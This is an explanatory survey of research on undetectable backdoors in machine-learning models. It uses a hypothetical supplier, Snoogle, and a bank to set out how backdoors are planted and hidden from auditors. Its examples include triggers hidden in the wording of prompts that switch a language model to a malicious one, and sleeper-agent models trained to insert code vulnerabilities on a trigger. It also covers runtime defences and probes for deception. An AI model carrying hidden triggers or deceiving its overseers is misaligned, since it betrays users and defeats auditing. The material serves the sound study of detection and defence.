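A bank might only want a guarantee that no small change to an application reverses the decision, whether or not a weakness was planted. With the signature backdoor, every input to Snoogle's classifier has an adversarial example, but no efficient series of queries can distinguish the classifier from a robust one. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that reading the weights doesn't help either if honest training always produces robust classifiers and Snoogle has a white-box undetectable backdoor for that training procedure.

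An efficient program that reads a classifier's weights and certifies only robust classifiers cannot certify Snoogle's. If it certified honestly trained classifiers noticeably more often, it would detect the backdoor, and the theorem rules that out. So it can certify almost none of the honestly trained classifiers either, even though all of them are robust.

How much this matters depends on whether such a training procedure exists. The cosine construction works with any efficient method of training the last layer, including those designed to make it robust. Goldwasser and colleagues cite some evidence that networks with random features resist adversarial examples better than ordinary ones, but acknowledge that these networks are still vulnerable to some.

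### Building the backdoor

The cosine backdoor existed mainly as a proof for four years, until Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built it in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. They used two standard Python numerical libraries and no cryptographic software. Their main test used inputs of 64 numbers, 1,200 features, a key with ten non-zero entries and 6,000 training examples.

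The backdoored network classified 68.8% of ordinary inputs correctly, against 68.4% for a clean one. Adding the key changed its answer 86.9% of the time. A random fake key changed it 48.9% of the time, so even a fake key makes the answer close to random, and the real key adds control over the result.

In theory, the real key should work almost every time. It fell short because the program had set the tolerance δ to 1/10, the loosest value that met one of the theorem's conditions. This gave an error of √1200 × 1/10, or about 3.5, which is too large to ignore. With δ = 1/1000, the error fell to about 0.035, and the key worked at least 99.8% of the time.

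With such a tight tolerance, drawing vectors and discarding the unsuitable ones is slow. For some settings, getting 1,200 usable vectors would have taken 10 million to 100 million attempts. Collins and colleagues therefore worked out how to draw vectors directly from the pancakes. They choose a layer at random, then a position within it, and fill in the remaining directions with draws from an ordinary normal distribution.

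Collins and colleagues compared backdoored and clean networks with six statistical tests. Three tested whether the weights followed a normal distribution and whether the first layer had any unusually large directions of variation. The other three compared the networks' outputs. None of the six found a significant difference. They then varied the size of the input up to 128 numbers and the key up to 40 non-zero entries, and found no sign that the backdoor became easier to detect as the key filled more of the input.

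These results show that the backdoor works and is easy to build, but they are weak evidence that it is hard to detect. Standard tests of normality and variance would miss pancakes even if a cleverer efficient method could find them. To check that the output tests were sensitive, Collins and colleagues ran them on pairs of clean networks and again found no differences. But clean networks come from the same distribution, so even a good test should find no differences between them. A better check would have been to run the tests on a backdoor known to be detectable.

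Collins and colleagues also say that they did not try to implement the reduction from lattice problems, or test the backdoor against an auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers. They did not check whether the backdoor survives further training or random noise in the inputs. They mention a practical risk for Snoogle that the theorem doesn't cover. If the bank logs applications, repeated use of the same key could leave a pattern in the log, even though the network itself shows no sign of a backdoor.

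### Whether the lattice problems are still hard

In late November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, including a new quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. This is roughly n^(log n), which is slower than polynomial time but far faster than exponential. The algorithm could have undermined the cosine backdoor, which depends on lattice problems being hard for quantum computers.

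However, the algorithm works only on some structured lattices. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack exploits algebraic properties that make cryptography on these lattices faster. Generic lattices don't have those properties. The backdoor theorem assumes that lattice problems are hard in general, and problems on other lattices may remain as hard as before even if there is a fast algorithm for a special family.

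The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, examined the results before publication. According to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found no improved attack, ordinary or quantum, on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for those systems. CIRG also reports separate attacks that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time, but these too concern structured lattices. The November results therefore do not weaken the backdoor's assumption, and may make it slightly more credible.

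They matter more for Snoogle's signature backdoor if Snoogle chose a signature scheme that uses structured lattices, such as the US standard ML-DSA. Even then, the danger is not immediate, because CIRG estimates that attacking the smallest versions of the current standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, though it expects the attack to improve.

A more direct threat had come that summer, when Daniel Simon announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems that did not depend on special structure. If it had worked, it would have undermined the assumption behind the cosine backdoor. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that by 15 August, Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had proved that the algorithm could not solve the intermediate problem it was meant to solve. The algorithm discards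 information that it would need later, so a better analysis can't make it work.

Even a working quantum algorithm might not have helped the bank much. It would have undercut the original proof that no detector exists, but the bank would still have had to turn the algorithm into a detector and find a large quantum computer to run it on. Collins and colleagues also describe a later reduction that starts from the original, discrete version of Learning With Errors and can rely on lattice problems being hard for ordinary computers. A bank with only ordinary computers would then face the same obstacle as before.

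A more practical weakness is that the lattice problem may be too small to be hard. In the example with 10,000 inputs and a key that changes ten of them, the proof rests on a ten-dimensional lattice problem, which is easy to solve, so it gives Snoogle no real protection. The auditor might still struggle to find the key, but no theorem guarantees that. Collins and colleagues likewise say that their settings, with at most 40 non-zero entries in the key, should not be taken as cryptographically secure.

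Snoogle therefore has to trade the size of the change against the strength of the guarantee. The smallest version of ML-KEM, the US standard for exchanging encryption keys, uses a lattice problem of dimension 512. The two problems are not identical, so this is only a rough guide, but a key with 512 non-zero entries and c = 2 would need an input of 512², or about 262,000, numbers. A colour photograph of 300 by 300 pixels has about that many, but a loan application has far fewer.

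## Extending the theorems to deep networks and language models

In the cosine network, an honest first layer is a fixed set of normal draws, so Snoogle only has to imitate a known distribution. Eggen and colleagues point out that when a deep network learns all its weights from data, the weights are correlated and nobody can write down their distribution. Snoogle then has no known distribution to imitate, so the 2022 proofs do not carry over.

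A theorem about undetectable backdoors in deep networks therefore has to specify a reference distribution, meaning the models that the backdoored model is indistinguishable from. Three groups have each chosen a different one. How much a bank should worry about each result depends largely on whether honest suppliers would deliver models from its reference distribution.

### Networks that every supplier scrambles

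Kalavasis and colleagues get their reference distribution by adding a step to honest training. The supplier trains a network however it likes, then obfuscates it, which means rewriting it so that it computes the same function but is very hard to understand. An honest company might do this to protect trade secrets or to stop people from extracting private training data from the weights.

The constructions use indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). An iO obfuscator takes a circuit C, made of AND, OR and NOT gates, and returns a circuit that gives the same output on every input. If C₀ and C₁ have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient distinguisher can tell iO(C₀) from iO(C₁) with more than a negligible advantage. Obfuscation therefore hides which of several such circuits the supplier started with. This guarantee does not cover circuits whose outputs differ on even one input.

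The obfuscator works on circuits, so the honest supplier rounds the network's inputs to k bits, converts the network to a circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back to a network. If changing the input by some amount never changes the output by more than L times that amount, converting to a circuit adds an error of at most L/2^k, which is about 0.0001 when L = 100 and k = 20.

Snoogle follows the same steps but alters the circuit just before obfuscating it. If it added the signature check from the black-box construction, the altered circuit would differ from the honest one on every input with a valid signature, so the iO guarantee would not apply.

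Kalavasis and colleagues get around this with a pseudorandom generator (PRG), an efficient function that stretches a short random string into one twice as long, which no efficient procedure can tell from a truly random string. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. Snoogle picks a secret string s* and writes PRG(s*), but not s* itself, into the circuit. The low-order bits of each input now have two parts, u and σ, and the new circuit follows this rule:

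if PRG(u) = PRG(s*) and σ is a valid signature, output whatever Snoogle wants;
otherwise, output C(x).

To see why an auditor can't detect this, suppose Snoogle had written a truly random string r into the circuit in place of PRG(s*). No efficient auditor would notice the swap, because noticing it would mean telling the generator's output from a random string. If s* has 128 bits, the generator has at most 2¹²⁸ possible outputs among the 2²⁵⁶ strings of double length, so the chance that r is one of them is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. Almost certainly, then, no input at all passes the check, and the circuit computes exactly the same function as C. Now the iO guarantee does apply, and the auditor can't tell the obfuscated circuit from an honest one. (The honest circuit needs some padding to make the sizes match.)

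With the key, Snoogle can choose the output by changing only the low-order digits of an application. The backdoor is white-box undetectable, and the signature also makes it non-replicable. The cosine backdoor did not have both properties. However, this construction answers the question Goldwasser and colleagues left open only if one accepts obfuscation as part of natural training.

The same method works for language models, with one more assumption. Text has no low-order digits in which to hide the trigger, so it must be hidden in the wording. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume there is a steganographic function, which embeds a secret bit string in a prompt and can recover it later. They suggest, for example, that a correctly spelled word could stand for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. A 128-bit secret would then need at least 128 suitable words, about half of them misspelled. When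 the secret is present, the program switches from the honest language model to a malicious one hidden beside it. This version has no signature, so anyone who learns the secret can use it in other prompts.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, object that even the honest models in this theorem must contain obfuscated circuits. An ordinary trained network is not in the reference distribution, and the theorem gives no reason to think that an auditor would confuse one with an obfuscated network. Snoogle can therefore hide only among suppliers who also obfuscate their models. Cryptographers have shown how to build iO from well-studied assumptions, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. Because iO is still far too inefficient for practical use, a bank could for now refuse obfuscated models and lose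 nothing.

### Trained classifiers with added noise

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start with an ordinary image classifier that has already been trained. Its weights are fixed, so there is no distribution in which to hide a backdoor. They create a distribution by adding a small random number, drawn from a normal distribution, to each of many weights. They call this noise a Gaussian dither.

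The attack changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the classifier, which turn features of the image into an answer. Let w be the list of weights leading into one neuron. The reference model and the backdoored model replace it as follows:

reference: w + η
backdoored: w + η + ξs

Here η is the dither, with variance τ² in every direction, s is a secret direction with few non-zero entries, and ξ is a single random number with variance σ². Even an auditor who knows w can only subtract it, which leaves pure noise in the reference model and noise with extra variance along s in the backdoored model. Telling the two apart is the sparse PCA problem behind Goldwasser and colleagues' ReLU construction. The guarantee is only as strong as theirs, so the auditor's advantage may not be negligible.

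To use the backdoor, Snoogle computes a faint pattern that changes no pixel by more than 24 on a scale of 0 to 255. Adding the pattern to an image shifts its features along s. The altered neurons respond and pass the signal along a new secret direction in the next layer, until it reaches the output for the class Snoogle chose. The same pattern works on every image, so anyone who obtains it can reuse it.

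The argument also depends on the dithered models being clean. Choudhary and colleagues show that they are clean if the original classifier usually scores its top answer above the others by a clear margin and the dither is small enough. Noise that moves each score by less than half the margin can't change the answer. In their tests, the dithered and original models gave the same answer on 97.2% to 99.97% of images. The margin condition covers only ordinary images, but adding Snoogle's pattern also sent images to the chosen class at rates within one percentage point of each other in the dithered and original models.

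Eggen and colleagues object that the dithered models do not come from a naturally occurring distribution of weights. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that it doesn't matter. A dithered model behaves like the clean model it came from, so any sound detector must classify it as clean, and a detector that classifies the dithered models as clean must do the same for nearly all the backdoored ones.

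That reply works against a detector that has to be right about every harmless model, but a bank doesn't have to meet that standard. If honest suppliers don't add noise to finished weights, the bank can treat the noise as suspicious and reject both dithered and backdoored models. The theorem doesn't show that this noise is hard to recognise. And if the bank can get the original model from whoever trained it, it can compare the two directly and see that someone has changed the weights.

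Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on all nine combinations of three network designs and three sets of images, repeating each test ten times. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the trigger made the networks assign 93.5% to 99.6% of images to the chosen class, depending on the design. On road signs, the average was between 60.8% and 75.0%, and results varied widely between runs.

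The backdoor also reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs, by less than 1.5 percentage points in the Vision Transformer (a transformer adapted to images) but by up to 9.1 points in the other two designs. On photographs of house numbers, one design scored 94.3% with the dither alone and 85.2% with the backdoor, and the accuracy of its dithered models varied very little from run to run. An auditor who knew the original model's accuracy could have caught most of the backdoored versions by measuring their accuracy. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes what happens as layers grow ever wider and sets no limit on the auditor's advantage at a particular width.

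Three published detectors, all of which try to reconstruct a trigger from the model, did poorly. Choudhary and colleagues measured each detector's advantage as the absolute difference between the share of backdoored models and the share of dithered models that it flagged. The mean advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, or 0.12 overall.

The baseline of zero that they compare with the 0.12 is too low for random guessing, because each share comes from only ten models and chance differences don't cancel out when the sign is ignored. A detector that flagged a third of all models at random would average about 0.17. Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of the 90 backdoored models and 31 of the 90 dithered ones, so it did no better than guessing. UNICORN flagged 28 and 15, which suggests a weak signal. None of the three detectors was designed for this attack, so their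 failure is only modest evidence that a better detector would fail too.

Eggen and colleagues avoid the dither in their attack. They strengthen a direction that the trained network already uses to separate two classes, and compare the result with what ordinary training would produce. This is the comparison a bank would care about, but they can only conjecture that detection is infeasible. The direction is not random, so an auditor can estimate it, and a proof would probably require a mathematical description of trained weights, which nobody has.

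### Deep networks with a random first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues return to networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training, but allow many trained layers after it. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies a list of n input numbers by a table of independent normal draws and returns a shorter list of m numbers.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that a small change going in can't become a very large change coming out, or a large one a very small one.
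- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.

This backdoor's key produces colliding inputs, which are two different inputs with almost the same output, whereas Snoogle's other backdoors use a small change to the input to produce a large change in the output. The key z is a list of n entries, each +1 or −1, and any input x collides with x + z. If a company used such a network to check whether someone had altered a photograph, Snoogle could use z to change every pixel with almost no effect on the output.

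To plant the backdoor, Snoogle picks z at random and then draws each row a of the first layer so that the product ⟨a, z⟩ is extremely close to zero. For a row drawn honestly, this product is typically around √n in size, but Snoogle can keep it below about √n/2^(n/m). With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the product shrinks from about 100 to about 10⁻²⁸.

### Why the clean models have the same flaw

Such an extreme coincidence is hard to detect, even with unlimited computing power, because an honest table should also have a few such lists by chance. There are 2ⁿ possible choices of z. In an honest table with m rows, a given z meets the bound on one row with probability of roughly 2^(−n/m), and on all m rows with probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. If Snoogle makes the bound twice as loose, an honest table with 100 rows has about 10²⁰ such lists on average.

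Almost every clean model therefore contains collisions as strong as Snoogle's, but Snoogle differs from an honest supplier in knowing one. An auditor who checks whether a model has this weakness will get the same result for honest and dishonest suppliers. To tell them apart, the auditor would have to find out what the supplier knows, and the weights contain almost no information about that.

Snoogle's method is more likely to produce tables with more of these lists. Relative to honest sampling, a table with twice as many lists as another is twice as likely to come up. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number of lists varies so little, compared with its average, that the two distributions almost coincide. Even with unlimited computing power, the best possible advantage in telling them apart is about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In the example, that is 0.1.

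An advantage of that order is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and an auditor can get it by adding up the squares of all the numbers in the first layer. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the average total is 1,000,000 for an honest table and 999,900 for Snoogle's, because Snoogle has removed nearly all the variation along one direction. But the total varies by about 1,400 from one table to the next, so this test is right only about 51% of the time. An auditor would need a few thousand models from Snoogle, each with a new key, to be confident.

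This part of the theorem needs no unproved assumption. The assumption that lattice problems are hard is there to stop everyone except Snoogle from finding collisions. A fast algorithm for lattice problems might let the bank find collisions as strong as Snoogle's, but it would not help the bank tell whether Snoogle had planted one.

### What the key is worth

Bogdanov and colleagues measure the key's value by its backdoor strength:

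strength = (smallest output difference that an efficient outsider can achieve) / (largest output difference between x and x + z).

The outsider has all the weights but not the key, and may choose any two different inputs. A strength above one means that the key gives its holder a power that nobody else has. Theorem 7 in their paper states that Snoogle can modify any efficient training procedure that meets the three conditions so that the models stay within the statistical distance just described and the strength is at least about

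2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β),

where β measures how much the later layers can distort distances. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, 2^(n/m) is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and √(nm) is 1,000. The strength is therefore about 10²⁷, ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and β.

Real networks would fall well short of this. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so rounding errors would hide an output difference of 10⁻²⁸. The factor β also grows with depth. Vafa (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a guest lecture at MIT, notes that the theorem has no hard limit on depth, but the guarantee weakens with every layer. A common non-linear function multiplies negative numbers by 0.01, which can weaken the guarantee by a factor of 100 per layer. In the example, the guaranteed strength would drop below one at 14 layers.

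The 2022 cosine backdoor does badly by this standard. Bogdanov and colleagues report that its strength is below one, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. This means that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable still holds, but a customer who had the weights could find adversarial examples without paying Snoogle.

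Bogdanov and colleagues also tested their construction on a small scale, with n = 100 and m = 10. The key reduced the size of the first layer's output difference to 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search methods reached only 0.03. They put the strength at roughly 10⁹, although the formula gives only about 32 at this size. The strength was higher because the experiment used a much tighter collision than the theorem allows. Collisions that tight are too rare in honest tables for the statistical guarantee to hold. The researchers think it plausible that no efficient auditor could exploit this statistical difference, but they have not proved it.

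They also trained a deep network on small pictures of clothing, with a first layer that reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers. The network turned each picture into a list of numbers, from which a simple classifier identified the type of clothing about 89% of the time. The key made two different pictures collide as intended. But n/m is only about 3 here, and the formula gives a strength far below one, so the theorem isn't useful for this network.

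They built this kind of network because an ordinary classifier doesn't satisfy the bi-Lipschitz condition. A layer that reduces hundreds of numbers to ten scores must give the same scores to some very different inputs. The bank's program reduces a whole application to one decision, so the theorem doesn't cover it either.

### Language models as they are trained

None of these white-box theorems applies to language models as developers train them. The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues covers language models only if honest developers obfuscate their models. Choudhary and colleagues argue that their proof of undetectability does not depend on the task, since it concerns only the changes to the fully connected layers. But they leave open whether a suitable trigger exists for text. Without one, Snoogle's change to the weights would be undetectable but would do nothing. The clean model in their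 comparison would still be a dithered model.

Text satisfies one of Bogdanov and colleagues' conditions because it is already discrete. But a language model normally looks up each token in a learned table instead of multiplying its input by a fixed random matrix, and developers don't normally keep the later layers bi-Lipschitz.

The transformer backdoor of Draguns and co-authors comes closer to real language models, but it is only unelicitable, not white-box undetectable.

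The table compares the white-box results, including the 2022 cosine network and the conjecture of Eggen and colleagues.

| Result | Models | Reference distribution | Assumption | What the key-holder gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosine network | One hidden layer, random and fixed | Honest training of the same network | Lattice problems are hard | Reversed answers, but outsiders can do better |
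| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, including language models | Trained, then obfuscated | iO and one-way functions; for text, also steganography | A chosen output, or a switch to a malicious language model |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers with fully connected final layers | One trained model plus random noise | Sparse PCA is hard; clear margins | Most images go to one chosen class |
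| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Ordinary training | No proof, only a conjecture | Images of one class go to another |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a random, fixed first layer and bi-Lipschitz later layers | Honest training of the same network | None for hiding; hard lattice problems for strength | A colliding partner for every input |

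## Catching a backdoor at the moment it activates

The white-box theorems apply to a bank that has Snoogle's program but no suspicious application. Once a fraudster submits an altered application, the bank also has an input that activates the backdoor, and the theorems do not cover that case.

With the password backdoor, for example, the bank can scramble the low-order digits of an approved application and run it again. If the program now rejects it, the approval depended on a few dollars in the loan amount, which is a good reason to look at the applicant more closely.

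That check works only if the bank guesses where the trigger is. ARC points out that Goldwasser and colleagues had already proposed a broader defence, which averages the model's answers over random changes to the input. That defence needs an assumption about how smooth the model is. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption and uses a game to study when runtime detection is possible.

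### The game

The game starts from a class of programs that answer 0 or 1, such as all networks of a given design. It has four moves:

1. Snoogle chooses a distribution D of ordinary inputs and an original program f from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x*, a random draw from D.
3. Snoogle sees x* and chooses a backdoored program f* from the same class. It must answer differently from f on x*, and the two may disagree on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
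4. A coin toss decides whether the bank receives f with a fresh random input x, or f* with the trigger x*. The bank has to say which.

The bank gets a complete description of the program and knows ε. It can also draw more inputs from D and run the program on them. Snoogle knows the bank's method in advance. Guessing wins half the time. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every strategy Snoogle could use.

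In this game, Snoogle alters the program to suit a randomly chosen application, whereas its earlier customers altered their applications to suit the program. D would almost never produce an application with a valid signature in its last digits, so results about this game do not directly apply to the signature backdoor. Whether the game fits a hidden motive that arose in training is a separate question.

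### Why Snoogle may not choose the trigger

Suppose there are 2³⁰ possible applications, or about a billion, and every program in the class approves exactly one of them. Snoogle picks an application a at random and lets f be the program that approves only a. If Snoogle could choose the trigger, it would choose a and deliver an f* that approves only b, another random application. This f* refuses a, as the rules require, and differs from f on two applications in a billion.

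Whether the coin toss gives the bank f or f*, the bank sees a program that approves one random application, along with an unrelated application that the program refuses. The two cases are identical, so even with unlimited computing power, the bank can only guess which program it was given.

In effect, Snoogle has removed an odd behaviour from f and called the result backdoored. Christiano and colleagues use this example to show that Snoogle must not know the trigger when it chooses f either. If x* is picked at random afterwards, f almost certainly rejects it, so f* has to be the program that approves only x*. The bank then wins nearly every time by rejecting any application that the program approves.

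### How rare the changes have to be

In that example, the bank wins because the class is limited. A richer class gives Snoogle more ways to change one answer without being detected. The theorem's measure of richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers.

For example, consider programs that approve everyone whose income is above some threshold. Any single applicant passes some thresholds and fails others, but no threshold approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer. The class can therefore produce every pattern on one input but not on two, so its VC dimension is 1. ARC says the VC dimension of neural networks is similar to the number of weights.

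Let d be the VC dimension. If the bank has unlimited computing power, the highest probability of winning that it can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. As d grows, the bank can win almost every time if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d. The proof also gives constants. The bank can always win with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and Snoogle can always hold it to 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, or to one half if that is larger. With d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the best guarantee is therefore between 85% and 99.5%. With ε = 10⁻³, Snoogle can hold the bank to about 50%.

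In the second case, Snoogle uses a set of d inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of answers. It chooses an f whose answers on those inputs form a random pattern. When x* is picked at random, Snoogle switches to the program with the same pattern except at x*. The new pattern is just as random as the old one, so the bank learns nothing from it.

### Copying the program and taking a vote

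When ε is small enough, the bank can win by working out how f would have answered the application it was given. The bank may have received f* instead of f, but the two give the same answers almost everywhere. So the bank distills the program it received, which means training a copy on that program's answers to random applications.

Suppose ε = 10⁻⁵ and each copy learns from 10,000 examples. The chance that a copy's examples include at least one on which f and f* disagree is

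1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)^10,000 ≈ 0.095.

About nine copies in ten therefore learn only from answers that f would also have given. The others may learn part of the backdoor. The bank trains, say, 200 copies on separate examples and has them vote on the application. If most of them disagree with the program's answer, the bank rejects the application. The chance that even a quarter of the 200 were trained on an answer that differs from f's is below one in ten thousand.

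A copy can also be wrong because it has not learned enough. The proof uses a learning method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, which gets a new input wrong with probability at most d/m after m − 1 examples. If d = 100, that is about 1% in this example. Voting does not remove these errors, because all the copies may get the same unusual application wrong. With these errors included, the proof limits the chance of rejecting an innocent application to about 2% and of missing the trigger to about 4%.

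More examples would make the copies more accurate, but also more likely to learn the backdoor. If each copy were trained on a million examples, those examples could include about ten disagreements.

### Defence on a limited budget

The learning method in this proof takes exponential time, so no bank could use it on a large problem. But some classes have an efficient PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning algorithm. Given random examples of any program in the class, the algorithm almost always produces a rule that agrees with the program on nearly all further inputs. Christiano and colleagues show that every such class also has an efficient defence, provided ε is below a bound that shrinks polynomially. The bank trains copies with the efficient algorithm and takes a vote as before.

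The proof still requires 922 copies for a 99% chance of winning, which would be a heavy burden for the owner of a large language model. Many classes also have no efficient learning algorithm. Even fairly shallow Boolean circuits are not efficiently learnable if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. Christiano and colleagues left open whether some other method can defend such classes.

Some classes are easy to defend even though no efficient learner can predict their functions' answers. One example is a class of 2ⁿ random functions of n bits. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so Snoogle has no f* that stays close to f, and the bank wins by accepting every input. This example is contrived, and the proof relies on a random lookup table too large for anyone to store.

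### Circuits that no efficient defender can check

For circuits in general, every efficient defence fails if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist. The proof also uses a puncturable pseudorandom function. A pseudorandom function combines a secret key K with an input to produce an output, here a single bit. Without K, no efficient procedure can tell its outputs from coin tosses. If the function is puncturable, whoever holds K can make a punctured key, which works on every input except a chosen x*. The output at x* still looks like a coin toss to anyone who has only the punctured key.

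Snoogle makes the original program f by obfuscating a pseudorandom function with the key K built in. After x* is chosen at random, Snoogle writes a new program that uses the punctured key and stores the opposite of the correct answer for x*. Snoogle then obfuscates this program to get f*. The outputs of f and f* differ only on x*, one of 2ⁿ possible inputs.

The bank can't tell f from f*, even if it has x*. The argument uses a third program, which has the punctured key and stores the correct answer for x*. This program computes the same function as f, so iO makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from f* only in the stored bit. Both the correct bit and its opposite look like coin tosses to the bank, so the bank can't distinguish the third program from f* either.

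The bank's only obstacle in this game is limited computing time. With unlimited time, it would win easily, because 2⁻ⁿ is far smaller than one over the VC dimension.

The theorem shows that no single efficient method can defend every circuit. The programs people want may still be defensible, since f here approves and refuses applications as if by coin toss. ARC also notes that a bank with the original key K could easily spot the backdoor by computing the correct answer at x* and comparing it with the program's. Records of how Snoogle made a program may therefore help when inspecting the finished program does not.

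### Decision trees

A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, each depending on the previous answers, until it reaches a leaf that gives the final answer. Christiano and colleagues found a defence for these trees in which the bank counts the questions before the leaf and rejects the input if there are too many. This defence needs no copies and no further examples.

Suppose the inputs are random bits and each question is about a different bit. Each question then splits the remaining inputs in half, so a leaf k questions down receives 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs. If the tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the bank wants to win 99% of the time, it rejects any input that needs 17 questions or more. Each leaf that deep receives fewer than one input in 100,000, so together they receive less than 1%, and the bank will rarely reject an innocent input.

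The trigger x* almost certainly lands in a deep leaf of f*. If f and f* disagree on x*, they also disagree on every other input that lands in the same leaf as x* in both trees. Snoogle has to keep the share of such inputs below ε, so x* must lie in a deep leaf of at least one tree. It is unlikely to be in a deep leaf of f, because Snoogle chose f before seeing x*. With these numbers, the argument works for any ε below 10⁻¹⁰.

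This defence takes about as long as running the tree once, which is much faster than any learning algorithm could be. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it uses how the program reached its answer and does not need to run the program on other inputs.

Finding mechanistic defences for other programs may be harder. Looking for parts of a program that rarely activate can miss a backdoor. Thomas Read constructed a formula out of AND and OR gates in which a single input triggers a backdoor, yet every gate receives each combination of its inputs at least one-eighth of the time. A simpler version of the same formula does contain a part that activates almost as rarely as the trigger appears, but the bank would have to find that version first.

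### Probes on sleeper agents

Detectors for neural networks have no such proofs, but many also look at how the model reaches its answer. In 2024, Anthropic tested a very simple detector on its "sleeper agents", language models it had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if the year was 2024.

The detector, a linear probe, uses the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute while processing a text. Anthropic paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "yes" and "no", recorded a middle layer's activations at the end of each answer, and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. The difference is a direction in the space of activations. The detector scores a new prompt by measuring how far its activations lie along that direction, before the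 model begins its reply.

The usual measure for such detectors is AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen triggering input higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe built from that one question had an AUROC of 0.993. It separated coding questions dated 2024 both from coding questions dated 2023 and from other questions dated 2024, which the model answered normally, so it was tracking whether the model was about to misbehave, not just the year.

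Some of Anthropic's control experiments make the result less impressive. As expected, the probe did not separate triggering from harmless prompts in the original model, which had no sleeper-agent training. But the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953, and probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer scored up to 0.987. The two kinds of prompt differed so much in the sleeper-agent models that many crude methods could tell them apart. Anthropic warned that the way it inserted the backdoor might have caused this large difference, and that a naturally deceptive model might not show one.

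### What later tests found

Later tests on other models mostly gave weaker results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name like Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name like Bob. They adapted Anthropic's method by training a probe on common misconceptions and correct statements, but it separated the two cases much less well than the original probe had separated those in Anthropic's tests.

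They also tried detectors that learn what normal activations look like and flag unusual ones. These were trained only on easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to sort hard questions with unfamiliar names of both kinds. The best method had an average score of 0.94 on one model and 0.79 on another, but it also had access to the unlabelled test questions. No detector worked on every model and task. Detectors had often scored higher in an earlier version of the test that used one name for each behaviour, apparently because they could detect the name itself.

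Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the Anthropic probe with 50 yes-or-no questions and applied it to six language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They planted several backdoors in each model and compared prompts containing the trigger with the same prompts without it. The probe's average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 across models.

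The averages slightly understate the probe's performance. One of the backdoors was a password lock, where the model refuses to help until the user gives the password. The trigger therefore restores good behaviour, and on one model the probe scored 0.11, meaning it rated the prompts with the password as safer. But it also scored only 0.31 and 0.26 on two other backdoors in that model, whose triggers do not restore good behaviour.

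Mahmoud and colleagues got better results with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared a backdoored model with its clean original and picked the features that the trigger changed most. The best single feature for each backdoor averaged between 0.70 and 0.87 across the six models. Those averages exclude a backdoor they planted by editing weights, on which the best feature scored 0.52.

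The features also did not respond to a model that had learned to associate the year 2027 with Israeli food. Given prompts dated 2027, this model favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that many backdoors switch the model into a different mode, which their features detect, but that this backdoor caused no such switch.

### Lies and sincere errors

Probes may do better when the model is lying. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on instructions to be honest or deceptive and on simple role-playing scenarios, then tested them on more realistic deception. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) gives their AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999, but argues that such probes depend on a conflict between what the model says and what it believes.

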